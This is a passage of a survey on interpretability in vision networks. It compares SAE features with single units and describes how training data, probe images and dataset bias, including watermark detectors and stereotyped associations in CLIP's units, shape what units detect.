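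*DUNE* (2026) compares units and several kinds of SAE in the last layer of DINOv2, using automatic measures instead of human judges. One measure is how coherent the images that most activate a unit or feature are, based on their similarity within DINOv2. Another is how well a one-concept description of the unit or feature predicts its activations, including weak ones, across all the test images. The paper also replaces the layer's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and records the network's ImageNet accuracy.

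| What the measures score | Coherence of top images | Prediction from a description | Accuracy with reconstructed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Standard SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |

The better SAEs had clearly more coherent images than the units did, but they lowered accuracy by one to three points. Two other types of SAE had less coherent images than the units. The JumpReLU SAE rebuilt the activations almost perfectly but had the worst score for prediction, so a good reconstruction doesn't ensure understandable features. Three vision-language models also ranked the original units ninth of the twelve methods, just behind the TopK SAE.

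This was probably not a demanding test for the SAEs. The 768 units appear to be the outputs of the last block, which are added directly to the residual stream, and little in training pushes concepts to line up with single units there. Units might do better in a comparison that used the hidden units inside a block, or the last convolutional layer of a classifier like AlexNet.

Some evidence also suggests that SAE features have effects that arbitrary directions lack. Ferrando and colleagues described features by adding them to the activations for a blank image. When they repeated the procedure with random directions of the same length, the descriptions were substantially worse. But random directions are an easy baseline to beat, as they were for single units.

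The main objection to SAEs is that their features can change when researchers retrain them. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each of their six networks, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as stable if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with that of a feature in the second SAE. This threshold is far above what chance would produce among 768 units, but it still allows directions up to 60 degrees apart. Even so, only 50.1% of CLIP's features and 50.7% of DINOv3's were stable. DINOv2 had the highest share, at 83.7%.

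When the researchers counted only the stable features, no network's localizability changed by more than about 3 points, and CLIP's went down. People could therefore understand the unstable features about as well as the stable ones, which makes the instability harder to dismiss as noise. If two runs on the same activations produce different but equally understandable dictionaries, being understandable is weak evidence that a feature is part of how the network works. Units don't have this problem within a single trained network because they are fixed parts of it, although retraining the network would change them too.

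Researchers also disagree about how to measure the clarity of SAE features. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from language models. One model captions every patch of an image, a second takes the captions and activations for five images and generates a possible description of what the feature responds to, and a third uses that description to predict the activations on other images. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. The researchers checked this measure in a study with human participants. They found that it did not correlate with the standard measures for vision SAEs, and that those measures did not correlate with one another. This is a reason to be cautious about the DUNE comparison, where the ranking of the SAEs also depends on the measure used.

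### Splitting a unit into its parts

Some researchers try to divide polysemantic units directly instead of training a second network. *PURE* (2024) groups the images that activate a unit according to which earlier units caused the activation. It doesn't change the network, so the parts exist only in the analysis and nobody can switch one off. In 2025, Hesse and colleagues rewrote the weights of convolutional networks to split a polysemantic channel into several separate channels in the network. According to *DUNE*, which Hesse also co-wrote, that method needs class labels and leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret.

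DUNE needs no labels. For each unit, it collects the image positions with the strongest activations and calculates how much every unit in the layer below contributed to each of those activations. It groups positions with similar contributions, creates a subunit for each group, and divides the original unit's incoming weights among the subunits.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 on whiskers, 3 on wheels and 1 on edges. Cats activate it through whiskers and edges, and cars through wheels and edges. DUNE could split it into a cat subunit with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a car subunit with weights (0, 3, 0.5). A cat image with whiskers and edges at 1 and wheels at 0 then produces 2.5 in the cat subunit and 0.5 in the car subunit, which add up to the 3 that the original unit would have produced. Because the subunits' weights always add up to the original ones, the network's output stays the same for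 every image.

On DINOv2, the subunits scored 64.9 for coherence, higher than every SAE in the comparison. Their prediction score was 34.1, compared with 33.0 for the Archetypal SAE. The gap is slightly larger than the standard deviation of DUNE's score over three runs, which was 0.85. When *DUNE* repeated its procedure on the same data, the average similarity between matched directions was 92%, compared with 87% for the Archetypal SAE, which was designed for stability. The paper also tested the subunits in a model that captions photographs. Suppressing the subunits for an object such as a cake removed the word from the caption, and at several removal rates this preserved more of the other objects than suppressing whole units or SAE features did.

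No human raters took part. The method also assumes that different causes in the layer below indicate different concepts, which is doubtful in some cases. For example, InceptionV1's dog-head unit receives its input through separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, so DUNE might well split it into two subunits even though it represents a single broad concept.

DUNE also addresses only half of what superposition predicts. It separates concepts that share a unit, but it handles each unit on its own, so it can't combine the parts of a concept that is spread over many units. *DUNE* acknowledges that subunits of different units may encode the same concept. For example, the method could produce a separate car subunit for each dog unit that carries InceptionV1's car signal, rather than a single unit for cars.

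## How the training images decide which concepts appear

A network's units can match only what its training images contain, but photographs contain far more kinds of things than a layer has units. A kitchen picture shows walls, light switches and shadows as well as ovens. To study which of these things get units, researchers have mainly trained one architecture on different datasets and compared the results. Most of this work dates from 2014 to 2022.

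### One architecture, two datasets

In their 2014 study of scene classifiers, Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet's object classes and the other, their scene classifier, trained on Places. They ran both on 100,000 object pictures from ImageNet's test set and 108,000 scene pictures from SUN, a separate collection. For each layer, they took the 100 pictures with the highest average activation and counted how many came from ImageNet.

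| Layer | Network trained on ImageNet | Network trained on Places |
|---|---|---|
| pool2 (after the second convolutional layer) | 55% | 47% |
| fc7 (the last hidden layer) | 78% | 24% |

If the source of a picture made no difference, about 48 of the top 100 would come from ImageNet, give or take five. Both networks are close to that figure at pool2, but at fc7 one is far above it and the other far below. They begin to differ markedly at the fourth convolutional layer. Early layers therefore respond to much the same pictures whichever dataset the network was trained on, as one would expect if they mostly detect edges and colours.

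In the last convolutional layer, the region of the picture that affects a unit is about 72 pixels wide in the scene network and 70 in the object network, so the size of that region alone does not explain why the scene network's units respond to scenes.

The top 100 pictures show what kind of image excites a layer. To find out what its units detect, Zhou and colleagues used workers' descriptions of each unit. The scene network had more units for whole objects and scenes, while the ImageNet network had more for simple elements, colours and parts of objects. Both networks had units for people, cars, trees and windows, but the other objects differed a good deal. Fifteen units in the ImageNet network responded to dogs, and several more to dogs' legs or bodies, while others responded to birds, monkeys and wheels. In the scene network, buildings had the most units, followed by trees, grass, floors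 and mountains.

Network dissection later gave the same ranking, which Zhou and colleagues found in architectures from AlexNet to the much deeper ResNet and DenseNet.

ImageNet produces fewer object units even though its labels name objects. The explanation in the 2014 study is that scenes consist of objects, so detecting objects is a natural step towards recognising a scene. Objects consist of parts, so the corresponding step in an object classifier is to detect parts. The dog units also fit this account, though less obviously, because ImageNet's classes include many breeds of dog, and detecting a dog is a useful step towards identifying its breed.

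A network with fewer object detectors can still be more useful for a new task. In the original dissection study, Bau and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's activations to recognise human actions in photographs. The classifier did best with activations from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which had fewer unique object detectors than the same design trained on Places. They suggest that performance depends on how well the detected concepts suit the new task, as well as how many there are.

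### Common objects and useful objects

A scene network may simply learn units for the objects it sees most often. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the 8,220 annotated SUN photographs, which cover the same 205 types of place as the training set. A few objects, such as walls, windows and chairs, are very common in these photographs, and most are rare. The correlation between how often an object appears and how many units in the last convolutional layer detect it was 0.54.

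They then measured how useful each object is for telling scenes apart. Using the annotations, they calculated how well the presence of each object alone identifies each type of scene, then counted the scene types for which each object was the most informative. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units for that object.

An object can be common in the training images and still barely help the network tell scenes apart. In a made-up example, walls are visible in 90% of bedroom pictures and 88% of pictures of other rooms, while beds are visible in 95% of bedrooms and 2% of other rooms. Seeing a wall multiplies the odds of a bedroom by 0.90/0.88, or about 1.02, and seeing a bed multiplies them by 0.95/0.02, or about 48. In the real network, walls come well down the list of objects with units, next to lighthouses and water towers, even though they are the most common object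 in the image annotations.

Frequency might not matter at all once usefulness is taken into account, since a common object has more opportunities to be the most informative one. Let $r$ be the correlation between frequency and usefulness. The correlation between frequency and number of units among equally useful objects is then

$$\frac{0.54 - 0.84\,r}{\sqrt{(1-0.84^2)(1-r^2)}}.$$

This is zero when $r$ is about 0.64. Common objects still get more units than their usefulness alone would predict if frequency and usefulness are less closely related than that, and fewer if they are more closely related.

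The 0.84 correlation is good evidence that the labels help select the concepts, because an object's usefulness depends on which scenes the network has to tell apart. However, Zhou and colleagues measured frequency and usefulness on SUN, not on the training images. With about 40 annotated photographs per type of place, chance could easily determine which object appeared most informative for a type. They also matched the workers' descriptions to SUN's object names by hand. Errors from these sources would probably weaken a real correlation rather than create one.

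### Training an existing network on new pictures

Units in two networks trained from scratch do not correspond to each other, so it is impossible to trace what the first network's dog unit became in the second. Units can be traced through *fine-tuning*, which starts from a trained network's weights and continues training on a new dataset. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet in both directions between two datasets and followed the 256 units of its last convolutional layer.

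After a network trained on ImageNet was trained further on Places, 139 units (54%) still detected the same concept. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Two other dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in Places categories such as pasture and corral. During the training on Places, the number of different objects with a detector fell and then rose.

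In the other direction, from Places to ImageNet, 135 units (53%) kept their concept. Several of the others became dog detectors, and the number of different objects slowly fell. One unit's label changed from hair to dog early on.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the old and new concepts of the 117 units that changed when the network moved from ImageNet to Places.

| What the old and new concepts have in common | Units |
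|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

The white-dog unit changed gradually during fine-tuning, its label becoming "white", then "crystalline", and finally "waterfall". Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights in small steps, and a unit that already responds to something white and textured needs less adjustment to detect waterfalls than a unit for wheels does. A waterfall unit is useful for the new dataset, and the weights learned from the old dataset influence which unit becomes one.

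The table probably overstates how much survives. Many pairs of unrelated concepts share a shape, texture or colour, so 109 similar pairs out of 117 might not be far above chance. Sorting randomly paired concepts in the same way would provide a baseline.

After fine-tuning, 139 of the 256 units (54%) kept their concepts. If fine-tuning had reassigned concepts at random, only a few percent would have kept theirs, so this result is certainly not chance. But some of the 117 changes may have nothing to do with the new pictures, because a unit that matches two concepts almost equally well can switch labels after a tiny change in its weights. Continuing to train the ImageNet network on more ImageNet pictures would show how many labels change even when the dataset stays the same.

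The fine-tuned networks were almost as accurate as networks trained from scratch, and they reached that accuracy sooner. A network can therefore classify scenes well while keeping many of the units it learned for classifying objects.

### Generators for different rooms

Bau and colleagues changed the training images without changing any labels by training Progressive GANs on separate LSUN categories. They then dissected layer4 of each generator. The kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, while the conference room generator had units for seats. As the bedroom generator trained, more of its units matched objects, and the matches became closer.

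Stove units appear in the kitchen generator, which is unsurprising because a generator that never draws stoves doesn't need them. The ablation results are more informative because they concern windows, which several generators draw. Bau and colleagues searched each of five generators for the 20 units with the strongest effect on windows, then ablated those units. This removed windows well from conference rooms but less well from the other scenes, where windows sometimes only shrank, became fewer, or were replaced by something that looks similar, such as a painting. Bedroom windows were as hard to remove as the tables and chairs in conference rooms.

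Bau and colleagues extend their hypothesis about conference-room chairs to these windows, suggesting that the difficulty reflects how optional the generator has learned an object to be. They point out that modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows, and the generator seems to have learned this pattern.

The way a GAN trains makes the hypothesis plausible. If almost every real bedroom picture showed a window, the second network could easily recognise a picture without one as generated. Training would then push the generator to draw windows, but not to draw the bare wall that should replace them. If half of the real conference room pictures showed no window, the generator would have to learn both versions, and ablating the window units might produce the windowless one.

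However, a building code applies to rooms, and a photograph of a bedroom won't show a window that is behind the camera. The hypothesis therefore depends on the share of training pictures in which a window is visible. A simple test would be to count these pictures in all five categories, since windows should be harder to remove where the share is higher.

The number of window units might also explain the difference. Suppose the conference room generator had 25 units that contribute to windows and the bedroom generator had 60. Ablating 20 would remove most of them in the first case and a third in the second. Such a difference is realistic, since one layer of the living-room generator has about twice as many sofa units as a layer of the dining-room generator has table units. Ablating units until the windows disappear would help tell the explanations apart. If bedroom windows vanished after 50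 units were ablated and left a normal wall, the generator would have been able to draw a windowless bedroom all along.

Both explanations can be true, because more units may come to represent an object that appears in almost every training image. The most direct test would be to retrain the bedroom generator after removing many of the pictures with windows. If the hypothesis is right, windows should then be easier to remove by ablating units.

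### What the probe images contribute

All these comparisons depend on how the researchers named the units. Broden, the probe collection used in network dissection, takes all its scene labels and many of its object and part labels from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. A network trained on scenes is therefore tested largely on scenes, with labels chosen to describe them. Counting unique detectors may also disadvantage the ImageNet network, because its fifteen dog units count as only one concept, although the scene network's fifteen building units also count as one.

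In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the probe images can affect the labels units receive. They labelled the units of one ResNet-18 trained on Places twice, using two parts of Broden: 19,733 pictures from ADE20K and 10,103 from Pascal, which has more close views of animals and vehicles. Of the 123 units that passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 with both sets, 60 had very different labels according to the main text and 69 according to the appendix, about half either way.

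| Unit | Best label with ADE20K (IoU) | Best label with Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | television (0.086) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the labels in the first two rows as similar and those in the other three as very different. In their full list, seven units are labelled pool table with ADE20K, but airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and television with Pascal.

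The network and its training images were the same in both cases, so the probe pictures alone caused these differences. Someone who tested two networks on different probe sets could mistake such differences for an effect of training.

Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the units might be polysemantic, with each probe set revealing a different meaning. They rejected this because only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both of their labels. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a unit's IoU depends on how common the concept is. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. Suppose a dog fills a tenth of each picture it appears in, and a unit fires on 0.5% of all pixels and covers 40% of the dog pixels in both collections. Its IoU for dogs would be about 0.39 on Pascal but 0.038 on ADE20K, just below the 0.04 cutoff.

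| | Pascal | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs' share of all pixels | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| Overlap with the unit's firing area | 0.48% | 0.02% |
| Union of the two | 1.22% | 0.53% |
| IoU | 0.39 | 0.038 |

The unit finds dogs equally well in both image sets, yet it scores as an excellent dog detector in Pascal and fails the cut-off in ADE20K. Its best label in ADE20K would be whatever else it responds to there. Unit 239 could have got its horse and pool table labels in the same way, if it responds to both. In other cases, one label is probably just a poor fit. Unit 257 matches buses very well in Pascal and barely passes as a tent detector in ADE20K, so it is most likely a bus unit.

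The problem affects directions too. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a direction in the network to each of 32 concepts, once with each probe set. The directions identified their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and two random directions in this layer typically have one about 0.04 above or below 0. The two directions may still detect the same thing, because many combinations of 512 activations can separate the same pictures. Testing each direction on the other probe set would show how far they agree.

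Pascal and ADE20K images differ even when they have the same scene label. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20K's show the whole room. To measure how well each collection represents what the network had learned, Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the network's last layer and retrained it on that collection's probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. They recommend using probe images that resemble the training images.

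This advice is sensible for explaining one network, but it does not settle how to compare two. ADE20K resembles Places, so using it for both networks might favour the scene network. Giving each network its own probe set would make the counts hard to compare. A fairer design would test both networks on scenes and on pictures of single objects. If the scene network had more detectors in both sets, the choice of probe images could not explain its lead.

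In the 2014 study, workers described units in their own words, so Broden's vocabulary could not affect the result, and they still found more object units in the scene network. The scene network's lead is therefore probably real, though its size in the later studies may be partly due to Broden.

For generators, the probe images are the generator's own output. If the generator never draws a stove, no unit can correctly be labelled "stove", so the list of concepts partly depends on what the generator draws. The labels also depend on the segmentation network, which was trained on ADE20K's scenes and can name things that aren't in the image. Bau and colleagues found units labelled "sky", "ground" and "building" in an older GAN that generates bedrooms. The segmentation network had mislabelled the GAN's distorted images, and the false labels disappeared when the researchers excluded the units associated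 with the least realistic ones.

*GAN Dissection* checked the labels in its better generators by asking people to describe all 512 units of one layer in a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word. The segmentation method gave 154 of these a confident label, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. The other 47 got no confident label. One of them responds to white bars at the top and bottom of a picture, which the segmentation network has no label for. The labels for this generator are mostly right but incomplete, so a comparison of generators that relies on such labels will miss differences outside the segmentation network's vocabulary.

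### Pictures, labels and tasks

ImageNet and Places differ in their pictures, but also in their labels, number of classes and number of pictures per class. Fine-tuning a network from one to the other changes all of these. When the dog units became horse and cow units, the network was being trained on pictures of pastures, but it was also being trained to distinguish pastures from other places.

The LSUN generators better isolate the effect of the training images, because they have no labels to learn and their design and training task stay the same. Le and colleagues isolated it further in 2011. They removed only the frames with faces from their training collection, and the best face neuron became less accurate. Both results show that changing the training images is enough to change the units.

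Isolating the effect of the labels requires the opposite experiment, in which the pictures stay the same. Comparing the scene datasets Places205 and Places365 comes close to this. Places365 divides scenes more finely but has fewer pictures (1.6 million compared with 2.4 million), yet the AlexNet trained on it had the most unique detectors of the AlexNets that Zhou and colleagues dissected. Finer distinctions between scenes may therefore require more object units. But this is only weak evidence, because the extra classes also add new kinds of pictures.

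A better test would train two networks on the same scene photographs with different labels. One could learn the type of place, and the other something that depends little on objects, such as whether the picture was taken in the morning or the afternoon. The 0.84 correlation between usefulness and the number of units suggests that the second network would have far fewer units for beds and bookcases. If it had just as many, that would mean the pictures matter more than the labels.

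The early self-supervised networks and the more recent vision transformers, all trained without human labels, differed from the label-trained networks in both their training images and their tasks, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the images from that of the task.

### Whether clear concepts need varied data

The variety of the training data may matter as well as their content. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed the diversity hypothesis. It holds that a network tends to form interpretable features at some level of abstraction when its training data vary enough at that level, and tends not to form them otherwise. The reasoning is that a network trained on too little variety can succeed by memorising details that rarely correspond to concepts people would recognise.

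One test of the idea used a video game, CoinRun, instead of photographs. A character runs and jumps past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random, so the researchers could choose how many different levels a network saw during training. The network receives one small image at a time. It outputs probabilities for its next action and an estimate of its chance of completing the level.

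Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to combine the channels of the third of five convolutional layers into a few features, so each feature is a direction rather than a single unit. In a network trained on many levels, these features responded to coins, saws, enemies and the ends of platforms. The network also used these features. When the researchers edited its weights so that the saw feature no longer affected its output, the share of levels it failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures stayed about the same. Making the saws themselves invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network also had other ways of detecting them.

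For the main experiment, Hilton and colleagues trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, two networks for each number. Two of the researchers judged eight features of each network without being told how many levels it had been trained on. The last column gives the average of the four judgments, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
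|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 67% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% (70–96%) |

All of the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so poor performance does not explain why some had unclear features. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level takes, and its features focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

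This experiment keeps the task fixed and changes only how many levels the network sees, unlike the comparison between ImageNet and Places. The trend is also large, but the judgments were subjective, and the two researchers sometimes disagreed widely. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues add that the judges could partly guess the number of levels from the network's estimates and stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. They call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

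The scoring method causes a further difficulty because it combines two requirements. A feature had to respond consistently to the same objects, and its effect on the network's estimate of its chance of success had to make sense, so background objects were not supposed to matter. Suppose a network had memorised 100 levels and recognised its position in each by a particular cloud. A feature that detected one of these clouds perfectly could still get a low score, because a cloud should not affect the chance of success. Training on few levels might therefore lower a feature's score by changing how the network uses it, even if the feature still detects the same object consistently.

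The number of training levels also affects how well a network performs on new ones, which Hilton and colleagues regard as the link between variety and interpretable features. The table fits this explanation only loosely. The completion rate on unseen levels rose by about 7 points both from 300 to 1,000 training levels and from 3,000 to 10,000, but the share of interpretable features hardly changed over the first range and nearly doubled over the second. One could separate the effect of variety from that of performance on new levels by keeping the number of training levels at 1,000 and improving performance by other means.

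The qualification about levels of abstraction comes from comparing layers. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has few visual patterns and a few simple rules. The clear features were in the layer that detects objects. Earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised arrangements of colour, and later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret.

The researchers also tried to increase visual variety directly by generating new graphics for the objects and adding noise to the images. They hoped this would improve feature visualization, which had produced only clouds of colour for this network, but it made no noticeable difference. They suspect that the network could still solve the game with simple visual shortcuts, and that variety may have to be judged by what the task requires.

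The hypothesis might help explain why scene networks have more object units than ImageNet networks, because scenes show objects in many combinations and positions. But objects are also useful for recognising scenes, which explains the same result, and both explanations could be true. Generators would allow a more direct test with photographs. One kitchen GAN could be trained on a million pictures of a thousand kitchens, and another on a million pictures, each of a different kitchen. Ovens and sinks would appear equally often in both sets, so if only the second GAN developed clear units for them, the variety of the pictures would be responsible.

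## Units that reflect biases and gaps in the data

A network can form units for things its designers never meant it to use and lack units for things they expected it to learn. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise drakes from photographs that all show them swimming. It might form a unit for green heads, which many drakes have. It might also form a unit for water, which predicts the label "drake" in these photographs but isn't part of the bird. It would probably have no unit for webbed feet, because the water hides them.

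Water is a *spurious cue* in this example, and the webbed feet are a gap. The head unit and the water unit could match their concepts equally well, so a high IoU doesn't show which will cause errors when a drake walks across a lawn. Gaps can also arise when the network fails to learn something the training pictures show.

### How image collections differ from the world

The water unit and the missing feet both result from *dataset bias*, a systematic difference between a collection of images and the world it is supposed to represent. Torralba and Efros demonstrated this bias in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 photographs from each of 12 collections to tell which collection a new photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

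Part of this is unsurprising, since some collections contain mostly street scenes and others single objects. But when the classifier was given only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it still identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection showed cars mostly from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in a third collection small objects often hid part of the car.

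These differences also affect recognition. Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested it on all six. Average precision was 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. Both averages weight the test collections equally, so differences in their difficulty do not explain the drop. Torralba and Efros could not measure how far any collection departs from the real world, because they would have needed another collection for comparison, and that one might be biased too.

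The 2011 experiments used hand-designed image features and fairly small collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated them with neural networks and a million training images from each of several large, varied collections. With three collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, a network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, and even AlexNet reached 77.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

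Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four are the only groups that include both DataComp and LAION, whose pictures come from the same archive of web pages. The network therefore seems to recognise, at least partly, how people gathered the images. As a control, Liu and He divided one collection at random into several fake ones. The network could separate these only by memorising individual pictures, which became impossible as the number of pictures grew.

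The most relevant result for hidden units comes from a network trained without labels on several image collections combined. Liu and He froze its weights and trained one linear layer on top, which identified the collection each picture came from with about 78% accuracy. The activations therefore contained information about each picture's source, even though the network hadn't been trained to identify it. This doesn't show which differences between the pictures made this possible, or whether any single unit carries them. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) set out to identify the differences. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers now use the same task to look for bias in collections as different as licence plates and brain scans.

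### Units for an object's surroundings

To find spurious cues inside a network, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, had people judge whether units respond to an object or to its surroundings. They used a ResNet-50 that its developers had trained to resist adversarial images, because earlier work had found the units of such networks easier to interpret. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 units. For each class $i$, they ranked every unit $j$ by

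$$\text{importance}_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\; w_{i,j},$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the unit's average activation on training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight from the unit to the class score. The product is the unit's average contribution to that score.

Singla and Feizi then took the five most important units for each class. For each unit, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five images assigned to the class that most activated the unit, along with heatmaps and copies altered to activate it even more. They also saw a definition and pictures of the class. Five workers judged each class-unit pair, which counted as spurious if most of them said the unit focused on the background or a separate object.

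The first study covered 232 classes, chosen largely because networks classify them especially well or badly. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the study to all of ImageNet.

| | Singla and Feizi | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Class–unit pairs judged | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Pairs judged spurious | 160 (14%) | 630 (13%) |
| Classes with at least one spurious pair | 93 | 357 |
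| Classes with five out of five | 3 | 15 |

The three classes in the first study with only spurious units were space bar, miniskirt and seat belt. Spurious units aren't always harmful. Hardly anyone photographs a space bar without the rest of the keyboard, so a network that relies on the keyboard to recognize a space bar will rarely be wrong. Other cues are less reliable, such as fingers for "band aid". Singla and Feizi warn that the method may also miss cues that a heatmap can't show, such as a person's gender.

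Each judgment applies to a unit paired with a class. A water unit would be spurious for "drake" but appropriate for a class such as "lakeside". The problem in such a case is the weight from the unit to "drake" rather than the unit itself.

To measure the effect on predictions, Singla and Feizi turned from units to regions of the image. For each pair, they took the 65 training images of the class that most activated the unit. They used the unit's activation map as a mask $m$, with values near 1 where the unit is active, and added random noise $z$ there:

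$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m).$$

People can still easily recognise a picture with noise at $\sigma = 0.25$. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes in the unaltered pictures. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

Singla and Feizi found 34 classes out of 93 in which noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some region of the object. This criterion is lenient because it can compare the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging part of the object. For example, a class would qualify if noise on the background lowered accuracy by 25 points and noise on three parts of the object lowered it by 5, 30 and 40 points, even though the network relies more on the object. The averages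 are more informative. Across four ordinary networks, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise on the objects.

This is good evidence that ordinary ImageNet classifiers depend on surroundings, but only indirect evidence about their units. The masks came from one network's units, but the accuracy losses were measured in other networks. Noise on the water also affects many units at once, so the test can't identify a single unit that carries the cue.

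### Watermark detectors in ImageNet classifiers

Some spurious cues have nothing to do with the scene, such as the watermarks on many web photographs. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, found that three widely used ImageNet classifiers have units that detect them.

Bykov and colleagues' method requires no photographs. For each unit, they generated synthetic images that activate it strongly, then measured how strongly the other units in the layer responded to those images. Units that respond to each other's images count as similar, and an algorithm picks out those least similar to the rest. They then examined roughly the most unusual 1% of each layer by eye.

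In the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, the synthetic images for unit 154 contained shapes like Chinese characters. To test whether the unit responds to such characters, the researchers added watermarks of random Chinese characters to copies of ordinary pictures. The unit's activation separated the watermarked copies from the originals with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen watermarked picture had a 94% chance of activating the unit more than a randomly chosen plain one. A unit that ignores watermarks would have an AUC of 0.5. Because the characters were random, the unit does not depend on particular words.

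Units similar to unit 154 also responded to the watermarks, though less strongly. In MobileNetV2, four of the 13 oddest units appeared to detect Chinese characters. DenseNet121 had one such unit among its oddest ten, and a wider search found another that seemed to detect Latin letters.

When Bykov and colleagues fed the ResNet-18 the synthetic images for the watermark units, it mostly classified them as cartons, swabs, aprons, monitors and brooms. Synthetic images made to maximise the scores of those classes contained character-like shapes. This agrees with an earlier report by Li and colleagues that ImageNet classifiers associate Chinese watermarks with cartons. However, a synthetic image can activate many units at once, so these results don't show how much unit 154 alone contributes to the classifications.

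Watermark detectors can also survive further training. When Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned all of DenseNet121's weights on chest X-rays, the Latin-text unit's AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. The unit may have changed little because letters were useless for reading the X-rays. But hospitals often print marks on X-rays, and Bykov and colleagues mention earlier work in which such marks misled a pneumonia classifier. A text detector left over from ImageNet could make it easier for a model to learn to rely on these marks.

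Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that searching for odd units may miss a cue that affects a large share of a layer, because the units that respond to it are no longer unusual. An odd unit is also not necessarily a problem. In a version of CLIP, the oddest unit responded to white backgrounds, but most of the other odd units seemed to respond to rare, natural concepts.

### Social associations in CLIP

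CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the internet, so its units can reflect what people write about a picture as well as what it shows. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined units in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network. Many respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of written words. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and the printed word "spider".

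Some of these units connect groups of people with harmful stereotypes. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, lists a unit for the Middle East associated with terrorism, a unit for immigration that responds to Latin America, and a unit that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues also describe a unit that responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror", "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim".

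Many units are polysemantic, so a single unit can respond to two things for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Goh and colleagues therefore checked the association across the whole layer. They recorded all the units' activations for a picture of each word, then subtracted the average over 10,000 English words to remove what all pictures of black text on white have in common. The resulting activations for "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a cosine similarity of 0.52, the highest they observed between "Terrorist" and any word that doesn't contain "terror". An accidental overlap in one unit would be unlikely to produce this similarity.

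Researchers usually look for such bias by testing a model's outputs, for example by checking whether it matches pictures of mosques with captions about attacks. These tests measure behaviour directly, but only for associations that someone has thought to test. Inspecting units can suggest others. For example, one CLIP unit responds to children, toys, children's drawings and the word "parent". Goh and colleagues suggest that the model could therefore treat parents differently when a child's drawing is visible in the background.

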